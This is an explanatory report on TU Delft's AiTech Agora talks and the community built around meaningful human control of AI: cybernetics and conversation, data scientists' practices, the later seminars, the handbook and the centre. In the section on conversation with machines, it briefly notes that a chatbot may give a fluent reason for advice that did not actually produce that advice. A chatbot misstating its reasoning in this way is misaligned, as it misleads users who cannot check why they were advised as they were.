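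### Do more choices help?

The same app could offer 60 separate privacy switches. Users would have more options, but most would be worse off because few would work through the list.

Writing about the talk in *Cybernetics AI and Ethical Conversations*, Pangaro answered this by distinguishing options, which are anything possible, from choices, which are the options that are viable and suit this user at this moment. The 60 switches are options, while three well-chosen settings might be choices. The distinction goes back to von Foerster. According to Pangaro in *Invitation to Recursioning*, von Foerster disliked the word "options" because it suggested a large number of arbitrary variations.

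Pangaro's first axiom deals with clutter but raises the harder problem of who decides what suits the user. The designer of a video recommender could say that it already picks a few viable items for this user at this moment, so the axiom alone can't distinguish it from the interfaces Pangaro wanted. His humane interface differs from the recommender if it lets users influence how the selection works. In *Invitation to Recursioning*, he had already asked whether designs could enable people to design more of their own choices, which is a better test than the number of choices offered.

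Two further objections are harder to answer. The first is that people sometimes want fewer choices. A gambler may ask a betting site to lock their account for a year, but a designer who always increased choices would leave a way to unlock it. Pangaro could reply that betting isn't a viable choice for this person, but then the ethical judgment lies in deciding which choices are viable. The second objection is that the axiom covers only the user's choices. An app that offers to import someone's address book gives that person a new choice, but the people listed in it have no say.

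*Undeciding the Decidable* reinterprets von Foerster's rule without counting, as part of a case for renegotiating situations that only appear fixed. For the weather app, that would mean asking whether a forecast has to depend on selling location data at all, a question that adding more settings would not raise.

### Conversation with machines

One of Pangaro's slides put conversation on one side, with words like "human", "organic" and "emergent", and today's AI on the other, with "digital", "predictive" and "data-animated". Cybernetics was in between, with a "bilingual sensibility". A chatbot built on a language model belongs on both sides, since it holds a conversation by predicting text from data.

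Pangaro gave chatbot designers a talk called *Conversation is the Antidote to Bad AI* (Pangaro, 2021) and never claimed that machines couldn't converse. Pask's theory was partly a plan for building conversational machines, and his ideas can be used to improve predictive systems as well as to criticise them. *Conversation Theory for Design Agents* describes an attempt to combine the theory with a language model. The language model talks with a designer while a simple program picks out phrases from the exchange, builds a model of what they have established and corrects the language model's mistakes. The paper reports that the combination was more stable and performed better than the language model or the program alone.

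Chatbots do fairly well on two of Pangaro's three aims. A user can correct one and get a revised answer, and can change the subject at any point. The third aim, openness about what the system is doing and why, is much harder. A chatbot can give a fluent reason for its advice, but the user can't easily check whether that reason produced the advice, or what the company trained the system to favour. In a later seminar, Pangaro complained that technology draws people into interactions shaped by other people's algorithms "without our knowing what they do". He also asked what anyone would want from a conversation with a person who had no experience of the world but was good at stringing words together. Coherent sentences may be most of what someone wants for help with a cover letter, but someone asking whether to leave a marriage may want to talk to a person who knows what that is like.

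### Sosa Hidalgo and the people who build AI

Pangaro spoke about AI as a whole and said little about the people who make it. On 18 November 2020, Sosa Hidalgo had presented research in progress on how data scientists make sense of how they produce knowledge, and how their reflections compare with critiques of data science. Only a short summary of the talk survives, and it doesn't include the method or the results.

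The critiques he had in mind aren't named either, but *Engaging the Ethics of Data Science in Practice* describes a common one, that data scientists don't recognise their power and so use it carelessly. The article looks for common ground between data scientists and their critics, and objects that such critics turn legitimate concerns about data science into doubts about whether its practitioners are ethically aware.

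Sosa Hidalgo's later publications suggest a different diagnosis, though it is unclear whether they draw on the project he presented at the Agora. *From Datafying to Dataficing* (Sosa-Hidalgo, Pachidi and colleagues, 2024) is a qualitative study of data scientists developing AI for recruitment. The data scientists believed their way of knowing was superior, but their organisations used them mainly as support. At first they tried to capture the recruiters' expertise as data, which the researchers call "datafying". When that proved difficult, they settled for data approaches they considered good enough, which the researchers call "dataficing". This let them keep their professional standards, but they stopped learning from the recruiters and so failed to build something that supported the recruiters.

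For instance, a recruiter might say that a candidate would calm a quarrelsome team. If no column in the data records that, a data scientist might use years in the previous job instead. The resulting tool could be technically sound and still not measure what the recruiter was looking for. In Pask's terms, the exchange would have broken down because one side had stopped learning.

Professional pride may also affect how complicated a system is. *The Ongoing Quest For Complicatedness* (2024), an ethnographic study from the same research, found that data science practitioners deliberately made their algorithms more complicated at some points in development and simpler at others. The researchers interpret this as the practitioners' way of keeping an identity as craft workers when their organisations treat them as ordinary IT staff. If that is right, an algorithm may be hard to explain partly because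 of what its makers enjoy building, and a manager who wants a simpler one would have to address that as well as the technical problem.

Sosa Hidalgo defended a doctoral thesis on in-house data science in December 2025. According to VU Amsterdam's *Congratulations to Mario Sosa Hidalgo on his successful thesis defense* (2025), it found that in-house data scientists are highly dedicated, and that their ideals can distance them from users because they avoid "subjective" data that might muddy their methods. Von Foerster had called objectivity a popular device for avoiding responsibility, since it leaves the observer out of the observation. The data scientists seem to have had a more sympathetic motive, wanting to do the work properly by their own standards, but they still left out the recruiters' knowledge.

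More ethical awareness may not help people who already care a great deal about the wrong things, though critics who blame carelessness would presumably prescribe it. Sosa Hidalgo proposed that organisations acknowledge the craft in data science and that courses teach the messy, political side of workplaces. Qualitative studies like these can't establish how common the problem is, and another study would have to test whether such courses bring data scientists closer to their users.

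## Did the series help build a community around meaningful human control?

According to TU Delft, the 2019 symposium had highlighted how much the work depended on collaboration across disciplines, so AiTech wanted to build a community. People could join it at the weekly Agora meetings.

Five years later, Delft had a community around meaningful human control. Its members had published a joint paper and a handbook and were opening a research centre. All of this came after AiTech announced the Agora, but the Agora may not have caused it, since TU Delft was also paying researchers to work on the subject. Better evidence would be examples of people who met at the Agora, or who started or changed a project because of something they heard there.

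### The authors of the four-properties paper

Thirteen people wrote AiTech's paper on the four properties. All of them gave AiTech as an affiliation, and all but Deborah Forster also listed a TU Delft faculty. Five came from electrical engineering, mathematics and computer science, three from mechanical engineering, two from industrial design engineering, and two from technology, policy and management.

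AiTech wanted this kind of mixture. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that no single discipline can achieve meaningful human control. They compare it to a puzzle in which computer scientists, designers, engineers, social scientists, lawyers and the people affected each hold an essential piece.

However, the Agora probably did not introduce most of these authors to one another. Eight of the thirteen had spoken at the September 2019 symposium, before AiTech's first known invitation to the Agora. Faculties were also collaborating six months before the earliest Agora talk with a known date. In May 2020, TU Delft reported, Evgeni Aizenberg of the computer science faculty and Jeroen van den Hoven, a philosopher in the technology, policy and management faculty, released a paper on designing AI for human rights.

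None of the thirteen gave any of the five documented talks. Forster is the only one known to have had a role in a session, very probably as Pangaro's conversation partner in 2020. Others may have hosted meetings, but the 2022 announcements give only AiTech's shared email address, and Sosa Hidalgo recorded the host of the November 2020 talk as "the AITech group".

The authors could still have worked out their ideas at the Agora. They used a design method in which a team starts with the result it wants and the principle that should produce it, then invents something that applies the principle. Here the result was meaningful human control and the principle was tracking and tracing. The method takes repeated discussion among the same people, which weekly meetings would have allowed, but a series of talks by different speakers suits it less well. The authors don't say in the paper where or when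 their discussions took place, and in the acknowledgement they thank only Filippo Santoni de Sio, for comments on an earlier version.

### What the speakers gained

The most direct testimony comes from Bozzon, then a professor, department head and member of AiTech's core team. In the abstract for his May 2022 talk, published by TU Delft, he called the discussions of meaningful human control around AiTech "profound, informative, and inspiring", though he still considered himself a novice. AiTech had therefore drawn in a senior researcher whose work had developed separately from the concept, and the Agora gave him a chance to ask colleagues how the two fitted together.

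Bozzon's testimony is stronger evidence for AiTech than for the Agora. He praised discussions "in the context of the AI Tech institute (and beyond)" without saying where they took place, and he had joined the team before he gave the talk. He was also unlikely to complain in an abstract written for his new colleagues. Still, he was a newcomer comparing his research with the group's main paper in front of its members, which is what AiTech had said the meetings were for.

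The other speakers offer weaker evidence. Sosa Hidalgo presented unfinished research from another university, which fits AiTech's promise of an exchange of ideas, but the record of the talk doesn't include what the audience contributed. Alfrink listed his talk under a title beginning with "Meaningful Human Control". AiTech may have led him to think of contestability in those terms, or he may just have chosen a title that suited his hosts.

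### The 2024 seminars

Two years after the last documented Agora talk, Mondai House of AI, a venue for AI events at TU Delft, started another series of midday meetings. Its *Seminar Series on Meaningful Human-AI Interactions for a Digital Society* brought together researchers, policymakers and practitioners. Mondai announced at least four sessions.

| Date in 2024 | Subject | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
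| 8 May | How to design meaningful interactions | Mike Lensink, Dorian Peters, Matthew Dennis |
| 5 June | What legislation and public bodies can do | Merel Noorman, Els de Busser, Dayana Spagnuelo |
| 3 September | How to define "meaningful" | Marc Steen |
| 8 October | Healthcare | Ujwal Gadiraju, Asra Aslam, Rik Wehrens |

Tilburg University's *Meaningful Human-AI interaction?*, an entry in its activity records, confirms that Noorman spoke on 5 June.

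The talk by Steen, a researcher at the Dutch research organisation TNO, came closest to the Agora's themes. A standard way to judge an algorithm that gives yes-or-no answers is an error matrix, a table that counts the correct and incorrect answers of each kind. Steen wanted the people who build and use such systems to discuss what the table leaves out. For instance, a family wrongly flagged by a fraud detector may go months without benefits, but the table counts only one more false alarm. In the abstract published by Mondai House of AI, Steen proposed learning from cybernetics to see AI as part of a larger social system, and argued that better conversations across disciplines could promote meaningful human control.

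The organisers did not present these seminars as a renamed Agora, though the two are easy to confuse. Mondai House of AI listed five supporters for the first two sessions: the National Digital Society Programme, Mondai itself, the TU Delft AI Initiative, the Web Information Systems group and the Digital Ethics Centre. AiTech was not among them, and none of the four announcements mentions the Agora.

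The seminars also had a broader subject. AiTech used "meaningful" for control that makes it right to hold someone responsible, while the seminars were about interactions that engage people and respect their values. A companionship app could do both of those things without anyone being answerable for its advice. The two series may also resemble each other because they shared a sponsor. AiTech grew out of the Dutch universities' digital society programme, which appears to be the first supporter listed for the seminars.

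### The handbook

The *Research Handbook on Meaningful Human Control of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) is better evidence of a community, because it shows who was working on the concept and where. Its six editors wrote the introduction. According to the publication record, four were at TU Delft, Daniele Amoroso was at the University of Cagliari in Italy, and Giulio Mecacci was at the Donders Institute in the Netherlands. Three of the Delft editors, David Abbink, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and van den Hoven, had co-written the four-properties paper.

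The book has four parts, on philosophy, law, engineering and questions that cut across them. The legal and engineering parts each have one chapter on vehicles, one on decision support, one on healthcare and one on the military. Readers can compare, for example, what a lawyer and an engineer think control over a medical system requires.

In their introduction, Abbink and colleagues write that they did not want to unify the debate or defend one notion of meaningful human control. The chapters reflect this. Ezio Di Nucci, for example, asks whether there can be too much control, although the field usually wants more of it. This range of views made for a better community than one whose members only repeated Delft's definition to each other.

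The editors trace the concept to the campaign against autonomous weapons, older debates about free will and worries that technology determines how societies develop. They don't mention the Agora, and none of its five documented speakers is among the chapter authors they name. One chapter, by Frank Flemisch and colleagues, offers a cybernetic model of human control, but it isn't necessarily a legacy of Pangaro's talk, because cybernetics was familiar at AiTech before then. In October 2019, Abbink and Max Mulder, a colleague from aerospace engineering, won an award for a paper called "Manual Control Cybernetics".

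### The Centre for Meaningful Human Control

TU Delft launched the centre on 1 October 2024, at an event that also celebrated the handbook. According to TU Delft's *Launch of the Centre for Meaningful Human Control* (2024), around 100 researchers and practitioners attended, from fields including philosophy, design, engineering and public policy. The centre's three co-directors, Abbink, Cavalcante Siebert and Arkady Zgonnikov, all co-wrote the four-properties paper. Forster was on the centre's research team.

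All five documented Agora speakers were academics, but the speakers at the centre's opening also included Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament, and Ilse Harms, who worked on human factors at the Dutch vehicle authority, which assesses cars before they may go on sale. The organisers also gave a keynote to a critic, the Syracuse University philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. He planned to argue that theories of meaningful human control focus too much on people's intentions and interventions. In his view, responsibility depends more on knowledge. People need to know when AI outperforms them, and then commit to deferring to it. If a hospital knows that a program reads a certain type of scan better than its doctors do, it might forbid them to overrule the program, which would reduce their control but perhaps save lives.

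The announcement of the event comes closest to crediting AiTech with building a community. According to Mondai House of AI, which hosted the event, AiTech, a separate project on automated driving and other initiatives had "fostered community building" nationally and internationally, and influenced Dutch and EU policy documents. This is the organisers' account of their own history, given for a celebration, and it includes no examples. It also credits whole programmes, so it doesn't show how much the Agora contributed.

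The Centre for Meaningful Human Control presents itself as AiTech's successor. Its *Meaningful Human Control Center* describes it as consolidating Delft's expertise, including AiTech and the driving project, which the Dutch Research Council funded. Some of AiTech's wording also carried over. AiTech had written of AI making decisions in applications "such as the driving of a car or the pricing of services", and the centre's *About us* has "from the driving of a car to the pricing of services".

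AiTech and the centre differ more in purpose than in wording. TU Delft lists three official objectives for AiTech: to understand what meaningful human control implies for science and engineering, to build and test systems, and to develop education. Community building was not among them, although AiTech had announced it after the symposium and pursued it partly through an open meeting. It became the main task of the centre, whose stated mission is to connect academics and practitioners. The centre does not name the Agora as a forerunner.

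There is little public evidence of what the centre did next. In July 2026, its page described its mission and origins but listed no dated activities. It may have announced them through its news mailing list, which TU Delft's *Launch event* invited people to join. If AiTech's old subscribers moved to that list, that would directly link the Agora's audience to the centre, but neither organisation has published who was on its list.

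Research on meaningful human control continued at Delft. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) examined how to put the concept into practice when people were using it in seemingly diverging ways. Calvert worked in traffic engineering and had co-written the handbook's chapter on automated vehicles. The publication record lists Calvert's traffic research group and not the centre, so the paper is evidence of continuing interest at Delft rather than of the centre's work.

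### Did the talks reach AI alignment researchers?

AiTech's videos also appear in the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, a collection from a different field. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and much of it concerns future systems more capable than today's. Volunteers at AI Safety Info, a project that answers questions about alignment, maintain the dataset, which people can use to study the field or build software that answers questions about it.

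On Hugging Face, the volunteers list AiTech's YouTube channel as one of the dataset's six video sources, along with well-known alignment channels such as Rob Miles AI. The description gives a total of 14,271 entries but doesn't break them down by channel, so the number of Agora talks in the dataset is unknown.

The listing suggests that somebody thought the channel was relevant to alignment, but it doesn't show that alignment researchers watched the talks. The volunteers list the channel as a whole, so they could have added it without watching any of the talks and without AiTech's knowledge. An alignment paper that cited an Agora talk, or a researcher who described learning from one, would be much stronger evidence.

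### Funded posts or open talks?

A simpler explanation for Delft's community is that the university paid for it. TU Delft planned for each AiTech postdoc to work in two faculties, so an engineer in such a post could ask a philosopher about responsibility without waiting for a seminar. TU Delft called AiTech a "mission-driven research initiative", a model it took from the economist Mariana Mazzucato. The programme set a distant goal and let researchers pursue it in their own ways, even in competition with one another.

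The posts and projects probably did more than the Agora to build the community, since the main results seem to have come from people already involved in them rather than from guests the Agora first attracted. AiTech members wrote the four-properties paper, and three of them went on to direct the centre. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who edited the handbook with them, had published together on control of automated vehicles by 2020, and the driving project had started in 2017, before AiTech existed. None of the five documented Agora speakers appears among the centre's directors or the named speakers at its opening.

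This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the names of most Agora speakers are unknown, and one of them could have later written a chapter of the handbook. Conversations also leave fewer traces than papers and centres. If a student heard Alfrink and then added an appeals process to a thesis project, that would have been a success for the Agora, but probably nobody would have recorded it.

The talks and the posts may also have mattered at different times. In 2019 and 2020, AiTech's researchers had many other reasons to meet. But the first posts were planned for only two years, so unless AiTech extended them, they would have ended before the talks of 2022. By then, the talks, which were regular and cost almost nothing, may have done more to keep the group in touch and help newcomers like Bozzon become part of it.
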